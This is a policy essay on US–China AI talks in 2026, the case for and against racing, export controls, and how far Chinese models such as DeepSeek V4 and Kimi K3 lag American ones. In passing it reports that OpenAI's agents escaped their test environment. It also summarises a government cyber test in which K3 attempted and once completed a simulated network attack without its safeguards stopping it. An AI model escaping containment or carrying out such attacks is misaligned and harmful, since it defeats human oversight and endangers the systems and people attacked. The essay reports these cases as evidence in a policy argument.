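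Washington also began to change its policy at home. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release, so that security agencies can test its ability to carry out cyberattacks. This work should give American officials more practical experience for talks about testing. But the tests are classified, partly because a published threshold could reveal what American cyber operations can do.

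### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The US government published no matching statement in the following weeks. Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements, while Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put up guardrails when the two countries were competing.

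Bessent also said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, meaning by mid-July. On 21 July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials now expected to meet in September. The reasons for the delay are unclear, but relations were poor that summer. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quoted an unnamed source as saying that China had "continued to escalate and cause chaos" with measures against American companies. Chinese state media said Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026), so each public was hearing that its own side would negotiate from strength.

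The first session finally took place during trade consultations held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, used Chinese officials' usual language for meetings, calling the exchanges in the consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive".

The summit that followed produced the clearest agreement so far. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, another exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. Xinhua announced the same three things. This is the only time in 2026 that the written American and Chinese accounts match point for point, apart from a disagreement over whether to say "super intelligence" or AI.

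The two sides' texts matched easily because they agreed on so little. Neither text defines an incident or gives a date for opening the channel. Bessent was more specific about what officials might discuss, naming AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the same report, Guo repeated that Beijing wants the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI, a position Washington does not share.

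Trump set his own limits in remarks reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said of American technology, "I'm not looking to open it up." Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested before the Beijing summit that the two countries "check brakes before setting off".

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, said on a panel that the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He reasoned that China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

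### Shenzhen and the missing text

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released his prepared text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the countries had "begun that important work" by setting up the dialogue, and warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences. The dialogue had yet to produce practical benefits, such as shared testing methods and a direct line for incidents.

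Accounts of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Its report does not mention military decisions. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached an agreement about military decisions, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

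The two accounts are compatible, since human control of AI in general would include human control of military AI. But a general principle from Xi is much weaker evidence than an agreed rule, and VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent also said at one point that humans must take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that the rule covers only "major" military operations. Most uses of military AI, such as a drone choosing its route or a program ranking targets, would fall under the first version but not the second. The Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand its use of AI and drones. The command does not contradict the understanding, since a person could still approve each major operation, but its officers would need to know which version applies.

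It is also uncertain whether officials held a separate working session in November. The Korea Times took the promised "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit, whereas CBS News reported that the governments had scheduled a dialogue specifically on AI. The two governments' trade council met by video on 13 November, and Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* lists tariffs and farm trade among the meeting's subjects, but not AI. Taiwan's UDN then gave 27 November as the date of the next official AI round. No outcome of that round is publicly known, and the date alone is weaker evidence that it took place than an account of the meeting would be.

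The United States and China have agreed to create the incident channel, but neither has announced that it is open. Until one of them does, it is safest to assume that an American official with an urgent warning about AI would have to use the ordinary diplomatic and military lines.

### What the unofficial meetings contributed

While official talks lapsed, scholars and former officials kept talking. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says its advantage is that governments can deny any connection with the results. Participants can try out an idea without committing anyone to it, and they have time for long studies, which serving officials lack. He does not claim to have more access than official negotiators.

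There are signs that experts' meetings have influenced government. Two days before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua published a list of narrow subjects on which the countries could cooperate, including technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November Bessent was promising both. But American officials were already discussing an emergency channel when her list appeared, and outside experts had been proposing a hotline since at least 2024. Because so many people shared the idea, it is almost impossible to tell which meeting brought it to government.

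In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety brought leading scientists from China and the West together in Beijing, where they proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later in Geneva, Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic. Chinese scientists had evidently taken that danger seriously, but their government had not adopted their view as its negotiating position.

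A better documented effect of outside contact is the creation of a Chinese AI safety body. In 2024, as the Biden administration prepared the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes, foreign experts told the Chinese that they would need their own institute even to be considered for an invitation. According to Sheehan, whose account rests partly on private conversations, Chinese specialists then pressed their government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to own it. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in 2025, though Sheehan is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its member organisations. The outsiders apparently had influence because they could offer a possible seat at a meeting China did not want to miss, which most Track II groups cannot do.

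Track 1.5 meetings are closer to government. On 25 August 2026, the Asia Society and the Communist Party's International Department hosted about 40 officials, scholars and business people in Beijing. The participants discussed AI along with trade and political trust, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). The first official AI session followed less than four weeks later. The Beijing meeting may have helped prepare for it, but governments had been planning that session since at least July.

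### Why the same history convinces both sides

Opponents of talks can fairly say that, since 2024, Beijing has accepted no commitment on AI that anyone outside China can check. They also fear that Beijing will again win easier terms by pleading that it is behind. The Los Angeles Times cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's negotiations on cybersecurity, both of which Washington came to think had put American companies at a disadvantage.

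So far the AI talks have not followed this pattern. Chinese officials complained about export controls in Geneva, and Washington tightened its chip rules again days before Shenzhen. Opponents therefore have a good case that the talks have achieved little, but a much weaker case that the United States made concessions to get them. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a conservative reading of the Beijing summit, comes close to this view. It found few major new deals and no change in strategic competition, and predicted that future engagement would be about managing tensions and testing commitments.

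The talks are harder to defend by their advocates' own standards. Helen Toner said after the Geneva meeting that the "real verdict" on the talks would be whether they continued, and for more than two years they did not. Hass replies that in his experience of Track II talks, progress is "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance. This may well be true, but it is too convenient an explanation because almost any period of failure would fit it.

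Advocates would be more persuasive if they said in advance what would count as failure. A reasonable test might be whether, a year after the September agreement, the incident channel has named staff and a shared definition of an incident. The military understanding could be tested much sooner. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and if they really agreed in Shenzhen, they could easily publish the sentence.

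## The argument that talks distract from winning the race

Even if the United States has made no formal concessions in the talks, opponents who see AI as a race fear that talking slows the American side down. But "winning" can mean reaching any of several goals, and talks threaten only some of them.

### What counts as winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made probably the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the first country to build superintelligence (in the researchers' sense, not the Trump administration's) will gain a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Others focus on commercial success. Harding and Smith (2026) warn in *The Trump–Xi Summit*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that better chips would help Chinese AI companies take market share abroad from American ones. For Bessent, winning partly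 means setting standards, because he wants the rest of the world to adopt American practices and values.

A company that loses customers this year can win them back later, so a few weeks' delay has little effect on market share. Standards are an even weaker reason to avoid talks, because nobody can persuade other countries to adopt a standard without talking to them.

The argument is strongest if the prize is military, but even then it holds only if three things are true. The first country to reach some level of AI has to keep its advantage, which it would lose if its rival caught up or stole the model. Talks have to delay the United States more than China, and by enough to change who gets there first. The winner has to be able to control the AI it has built.

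### Aschenbrenner's case and Brakel's reply

Aschenbrenner writes that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." He expects AI that can do AI research to make years of progress in months, which would turn a small lead into a decisive one.

He also argues that a long lead helps with safety, because a country two years ahead can use some of that time to make its systems safe, which a country two months ahead probably can't do. He would offer China a deal, but only after it was clear that America was going to win.

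This argument is better than the word "race" suggests, because part of the reason for wanting a lead is to have time to be careful. But it works only if the leader uses the time that way, and Trump has instead cited American leadership as a reason to avoid new guardrails.

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, answered Aschenbrenner's essay in September 2024 with *Panda vs. Eagle*. Brakel (2024) argues that an arms race makes sense only if someone can win it, and points out that Aschenbrenner himself calls controlling AI systems much smarter than humans an unsolved problem. If the winner loses control of its own system, it doesn't matter much which country won.

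Brakel then uses Aschenbrenner's military premise to argue against him. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, China and Russia will foresee this and may attack before America develops it. This worry is serious but speculative. In the early 1960s Washington considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, and decided against it.

The reply is weakest on what China itself would do. Brakel concedes that cooperation is foolish if China will race ahead regardless, and his evidence that it might not is mostly warnings from prominent Chinese scientists and signs that Xi was listening to them.

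By 2026 many people in the race shared some of his concern. The Center for American Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to back international efforts to pace the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Neither company offered to stop alone, however, and Anthropic said it wanted a mechanism that others could verify.

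### Whether talks use up scarce attention

A telephone line and a few meetings a year cannot by themselves decide who builds superintelligence, so opponents have to show that talks have larger effects. People often conflate three claims, though the evidence for each is quite different: that talks take officials' attention away from more urgent work, that they gradually lead to binding limits that only one side keeps, and that officials delay competitive measures to avoid spoiling the next meeting.

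Senior officials do have limited time. Bessent runs both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and he spent part of November fighting with a cabinet colleague over chip smuggling. But the two governments have held only two confirmed working sessions on AI since 2024, and American laboratories keep working while governments meet.

The most obvious American delay also began long before the current dialogue. In early 2025 the Commerce Department said it would stop enforcing a Biden-era rule on global chip exports and replace it. It did not issue a replacement until 16 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use. For more than a year of that period, there was no official AI dialogue that could have distracted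 officials.

The claim is more plausible for technical staff. An expert who spends a week preparing a briefing for Chinese officials isn't testing American models that week. A regular exchange on testing would often need experts' time, while an incident channel would need it only occasionally once it was running.

### Whether talks drift into one-sided limits

R Street Institute draws its warning about binding limits from two treaties. Under one of them, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships, and their navies planned around these limits for about a decade. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build freely, which left the others with fleets organised around rules Japan no longer accepted.

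The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a huge weapons programme in secret, while countries that kept the treaty restrained their own. R Street thinks an AI treaty could fail in both ways. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that breaks the rules may look just like one that keeps them.

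The history fits the argument less well than R Street suggests. The naval treaty allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States, so it was not a bad bargain for Washington. By 1934 the United States still had not built all the ships the treaties permitted, and Congress passed a law that year to authorise them. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, so although the Soviet programme was a grave breach, the treaty did not take away a weapon the United States wanted to keep. Both cases are good evidence that a treaty can give false comfort, but neither is clear evidence that the United States lost a race because it kept its word.

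R Street's argument also depends on talks leading to a treaty. It suggests, plausibly, that finance officials who want something to announce at a summit could agree to formal commitments on a technology they don't understand. So far they haven't, and Trump opposes international regulation on principle.

Beijing does seem to want tighter oversight of American AI companies. Before the September session, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a statement of China's conditions. CCTV wrote that if Washington wanted to talk about rules, it should first investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress replies that much of this is happening anyway. For example, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

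The United States has already imposed one-sided limits without any treaty. In 2026 Washington restricted the release of some American models, but it exempted Chinese open-weight models from the testing framework it had set up for frontier developers. Someone who fears that America will restrict itself while China does not has more reason to object to that exemption than to the dialogue.

### The engagement trap in November 2026

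Harding and Smith call their version of the third claim the "engagement trap". They say Beijing tells American leaders that good relations depend on the United States avoiding competitive measures, and makes sure that another high-level meeting is always coming up. American officials then become so anxious not to spoil the next meeting that they delay measures they would otherwise take. The paper is about diplomacy in general, not AI safety talks in particular, and Harding and Smith accept that meetings can be useful.

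There was good evidence for the trap before November. American firms need a licence to ship goods or technology to foreign companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department usually refuses one. In June, the Reuters report *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), published in The Straits Times, revealed that a committee of several departments had approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but Commerce had not published the additions. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, feared raising tensions with Beijing.

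The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay, if true, a positive signal for stabilising relations, which is the kind of encouragement that Harding and Smith describe. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* reported that by mid-November the department had still added nobody since October 2025, its longest gap in more than a decade.

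The best account of what happened inside the government, Caputo and Curi's (2026) *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, relies on unnamed officials. It reports that in May, in August and on 5 November, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war, and the other officials present replied that China was already doing what he feared. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but Bessent complained on television that several departments had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the suspicions.

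Trump then gave an explanation for the delay that closely matched Harding and Smith's argument. He said Lutnick "might have delayed" because otherwise "you could have a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. As he left for Asia on 16 November, he added, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there" (Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*).

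On the same day, three days before he was due to meet Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and the rule restricts exports to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This closed an important gap, because Chinese firms had imported few of the H200s that Trump had offered them and had been using American chips remotely instead. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

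Officials can act before a summit, as they did here. The Korea Times says that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology ahead of such meetings. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times describes them still holding hands and hugging. Four days later, with another meeting due in December, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed.

The strong form of the trap is therefore wrong, but the weaker claim that meetings delay competitive measures still stands, because November was an unusual month. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had just resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China, and the Commerce Department was under heavy pressure to act. He was back in his job within two weeks. Without the scandal, the delay might well have continued. Chris McGuire called the new rule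 "the first good-faith effort" to close loopholes in export controls in a year and a half, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*.

The Megaspeed listing was also narrow. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that it covered seven entities in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek was not among them. McGuire thinks the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's supply of chips, because Commerce left out a clause that covers chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips.

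The AI dialogue is much harder to blame for any of this. The administration had been protecting a trade truce and its supply of Chinese rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets. Officials had at one point heard that every car plant in the country might close within two or three months without more of those magnets. Ending the AI talks would not have eased that problem. Bessent, who leads the talks and would presumably be the official most likely to be swayed by them, pushed for the chip controls.

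China also has reason to avoid spoiling a summit. Before the Shenzhen summit, some American officials expected China to delay any retaliation for the chip rule until Trump left. A summit can delay competitive measures on both sides, so its net effect on the race depends on which government had planned more of them.

The unpublished listings would give a cleaner test than November did. If Washington lists DeepSeek and the other companies approved for listing as a summit approaches, without a scandal forcing it to act, the trap is weak. If the listings are still unpublished a year from now, Harding and Smith will have a strong case about summits, but still a weak one about AI safety talks.

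### Two ways to describe the choice

On 8 September, about two weeks before the first session of the new dialogue, Bessent rejected slowing AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month, Trump said the United States would not slow down. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps to show what might change their minds.

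Suppose each country either races or holds back by limiting the development of its most powerful systems. The numbers below rate each outcome for each country, with America's payoff first. Only their relative size matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing while the other holds back.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

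Racing gives America a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. So America should race whatever China does, and the same is true of China, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both holding back to the 1 they get by both racing. Talk alone changes nothing here, since each side would break a promise to hold back even if it believed the other's. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as inspections with penalties for cheating, would help.

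This assumes that they face the choice only once. If they expect to face it every year, each may hold back now so that the other keeps cooperating. Competition for market share repeats in this way, but a race for a decisive military advantage doesn't, because the loser may never get another chance.

An assurance game reverses the top two payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so each country prefers mutual restraint to winning a race that might end in disaster.

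| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| America races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

America's best choice now depends on what it expects of China. Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p to America on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is better if 4p is greater than 2p + 1, which is true when p is above 50%. If p is 20%, America should race, since it expects 1.4 from racing and only 0.8 from holding back. If p is 70%, it should hold back, since it expects 2.8 from holding back and 2.4 from racing.

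The threshold rises as the outcome of holding back while China races gets worse. If that outcome would be a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 0, America needs to be more than 83% confident that China will hold back too. So Aschenbrenner could accept that this is an assurance game and still refuse to slow down.

Bessent's "because" suggests that he sees an assurance game but thinks Chinese restraint is too unlikely to justify American restraint. The Center for American Progress says that, on a hopeful reading, Chinese cooperation could change his calculation, but it admits that perhaps nothing would. Trump's remarks sound more like the prisoner's dilemma, since he has stressed American leadership without saying what he would do if China slowed down.

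Even in an assurance game, promises are weak evidence of intent. A Chinese government that had already decided to race would still prefer America to hold back, because it would then get 3 instead of 1, so it would make the same promises as a sincere government. The economist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about games with payoffs like these. To change p, talks have to produce things that an insincere government would find hard to fake, such as access to records or the visible delay of a model.

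Both tables, however, are about binding limits. They give no reason to refuse an incident channel, because a country can develop AI as fast as it likes and still answer a call about an AI agent that has broken into a hospital's computer systems.

### What a rival's progress does to safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who study risks to human survival, modelled the trade-off between speed and care in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of a disaster is 30%.

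A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by d, the team behind can win only by setting its safety level more than d below the leader's. It will find this worthwhile if the leader's level is above d/e, so the leader chooses d/e, or full safety if its lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

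Both camps can use this result. A larger lead makes the leader more careful, as Aschenbrenner says, but so does lower enmity, which advocates could hope to achieve through talks.

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the danger. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the average chance of disaster is about 33%. If each also knows its rival's, the chance rises to about 42%. This is because a team that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut precautions, while a team that can't see its rival may be comfortably ahead, in which case cutting them would only endanger its win.

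This is a valid argument against telling Beijing how capable American AI systems are, or asking China how capable its own are. It applies less to information that both sides already have, and developers publish a great deal about their systems' abilities in order to sell them. Knowledge can also reassure the leader, since in the model a team that knows it has a big enough lead takes every precaution.

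The model leaves out most of what the two governments would discuss. Its teams cannot make agreements or check each other's compliance. Precautions always slow a team by the same amount, although in practice a testing method learned from a rival might reduce the delay. The race ends when the first team finishes, and nobody steals an AI system, catches up later or has a serious accident on the way.

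Most importantly, every team in the model already knows how much risk comes with each level of safety. In Geneva, the two delegations could not even agree that loss of control was worth discussing. If American officials explained to China how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, they would be sharing knowledge of the danger itself, which the model does not include as a variable.

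## How DeepSeek and later Chinese models changed the American argument

Every version of the race argument depends on how far ahead the United States is. Until early 2025, many people in Washington thought China was years behind. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model about as good as one of OpenAI's best and, in the words of White House AI adviser David Sacks, "we realized that they are only months behind" (Tom's Hardware, *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*).

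### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, which began as a hedge fund's side project, published a general-purpose language model called V3 in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. This saves much computing power. Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta that performed no better, took about eleven times as much chip time to train, on better chips, according to figures in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

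In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Its engineers started from V3 and used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. An early version reasoned well but mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. To fix this, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the engineers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning. They ended with another round to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

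R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's. DeepSeek also published R1 under a licence that lets anyone use or alter it. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's real innovation was V3, not R1, the model that had drawn the public's attention. He wrote that training models to reason was so new that small sums still brought large gains, so any company with a good enough base model could have produced something like R1.

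### What the training cost covered

Many news reports said DeepSeek had matched American AI for about $6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report states that this total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also leaves out salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1.

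Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the relevant generation, worth around $1 billion. On the podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026), Chris McGuire mentioned private guesses of about $500 million. These figures are much less certain than the $5.6 million, which is the cost of repeating only the final training run, but they come closer to the cost of building a laboratory that can make V3.

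Even the $5.6 million figure was less surprising than it looked. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also thought V3 was enough worse than the best American models to halve the expected cost again. By those estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei said his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's".

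In Amodei's account, V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and the novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost. Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, but later measurements by others support his estimate of the gap.

### Why some Americans wanted tighter controls

By the end of January 2025, Americans had drawn opposite conclusions from DeepSeek. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips. Amodei thought DeepSeek made the controls even more important. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies, a ban that might well cover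 joint work on safety. In April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which accused the company of sending Americans' data to China and copying American models, and called for stricter chip controls.

Amodei's essay is not about talks, but opponents of talks can use its reasoning. It has four premises:

1. More compute makes better models, and companies spend any savings on training even better ones.
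2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips.
3. Export controls can stop China from getting that many.
4. The country that has such AI first may be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

DeepSeek's efficiency does not refute any of these points. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a country with ten times as many chips still has ten times the capacity once its laboratories adopt the method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

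The argument depends mostly on the claim that export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips. Amodei pointed out that smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade much more easily than a hundred billion. But Chinese companies have not needed to rely on smugglers. McGuire told Mallaby, the podcast's host, that DeepSeek could legally have trained its next model entirely in American companies' data centres. Washington also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in December agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. The United States could probably deny China millions of chips, but it would have to maintain the controls for years, and its political will to do so is more doubtful than its technical ability.

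### Why others wanted talks

The case for talks depended more on DeepSeek's open licence than on its price. R1 was not especially dangerous, but a later open-weight model might be, and nobody could withdraw it once people had downloaded copies.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has made this argument most prominently, in a New York Times opinion piece in spring 2026. He explained it at more length to The Wire China. It also has four premises:

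1. Chinese laboratories will build very powerful models despite the controls.
2. They will publish these models, and criminals and terrorists will use them.
3. Only the Chinese government can stop them from publishing.
4. Talks would make Beijing more likely to do so.

Near-parity matters less to this argument than it seems to, because the danger from criminals depends on what a model can do, not on how it compares with the best American one. Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April 2026. If Chinese open-weight models are eight months behind, an equivalent that anyone can download would arrive around December 2026. Tighter controls that stretched the lag to two years would delay it until April 2028. The delay would be valuable because companies would have much longer to fix their software, but it would not prevent the model's release.

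Washington could also act, so the claim that only Beijing can is too strong. In an interview published as *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), McGuire says he would ban American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models and ban anyone from running them on American chips. The best Chinese models are now too large to run on an ordinary computer, so these bans could stop many small groups from using them. The bans would be less effective against criminal groups that can get their own chips, or against governments.

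Mallaby's argument is weakest on whether talks would change anything. One Chinese chief executive told him the company wasn't sure how much longer it could keep its models open. His interviewer, Eliot Chen, asked why talks are necessary if China is going to restrict these models for its own reasons. Mallaby replied that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home but allow its export because the model would disrupt Western computer systems. This explains why Washington would want an agreement, but Beijing would have reason to refuse one if it wanted that disruption.

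Advocates of talks disagree about whether Washington should ask China to stop publishing the weights of its most powerful models. Mallaby wants China to stop, while MacCarthy and Schonander advise against demanding it. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who debated Mallaby, doubts that negotiators could define what an AI treaty forbids. Nuclear weapons look quite different from civilian reactors, but the same AI model can do both harmless and harmful work.

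### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V4 in spring 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, put the gap at about eight months.

The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On a public set of advanced science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train a model on material close to a public test, sometimes without meaning to. Strong models also all score near the top of an easy test, so it is a poor measure of the gap between them. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results.

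CAISI then combined the test results using a method that psychologists developed for school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. By this measure, eight months is a large gap, because the scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that V4 completes half the time.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, claiming that it was comparable to the best American models on the market. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested how well it could attack computers, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. In 41 tests of attacking a web browser's code, K3 never gained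 the ability to run arbitrary programs on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended business without human help once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network was an easy target because it had no human defenders. Still, people who worry about criminals can point to K3 as a model well behind the frontier that is already somewhat dangerous.

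McGuire drew a different lesson. The White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data distilled from American models. If so, China was keeping up by becoming more dependent on American technology. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks a thin lead leaves the United States little room for caution. He also expects Chinese laboratories to cut corners on safety if they believe they can catch up.

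### How large the lead is

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 range from two months to about eight. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gave the lowest estimate, two to three months, down from 12 to 14. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, which it has used to compare the two countries since 2023. UK AISI tested only cyber abilities for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* McGuire used eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote before the Beijing summit.

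| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Asia Society | Chinese and American frontier models | 2–3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4–7 |
| Froman and McGuire | China and the United States, after Kimi K3 | 6–8 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
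| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and public American models, five fields | About 8 |
| McGuire | China and the United States, before the Beijing summit | 8 |

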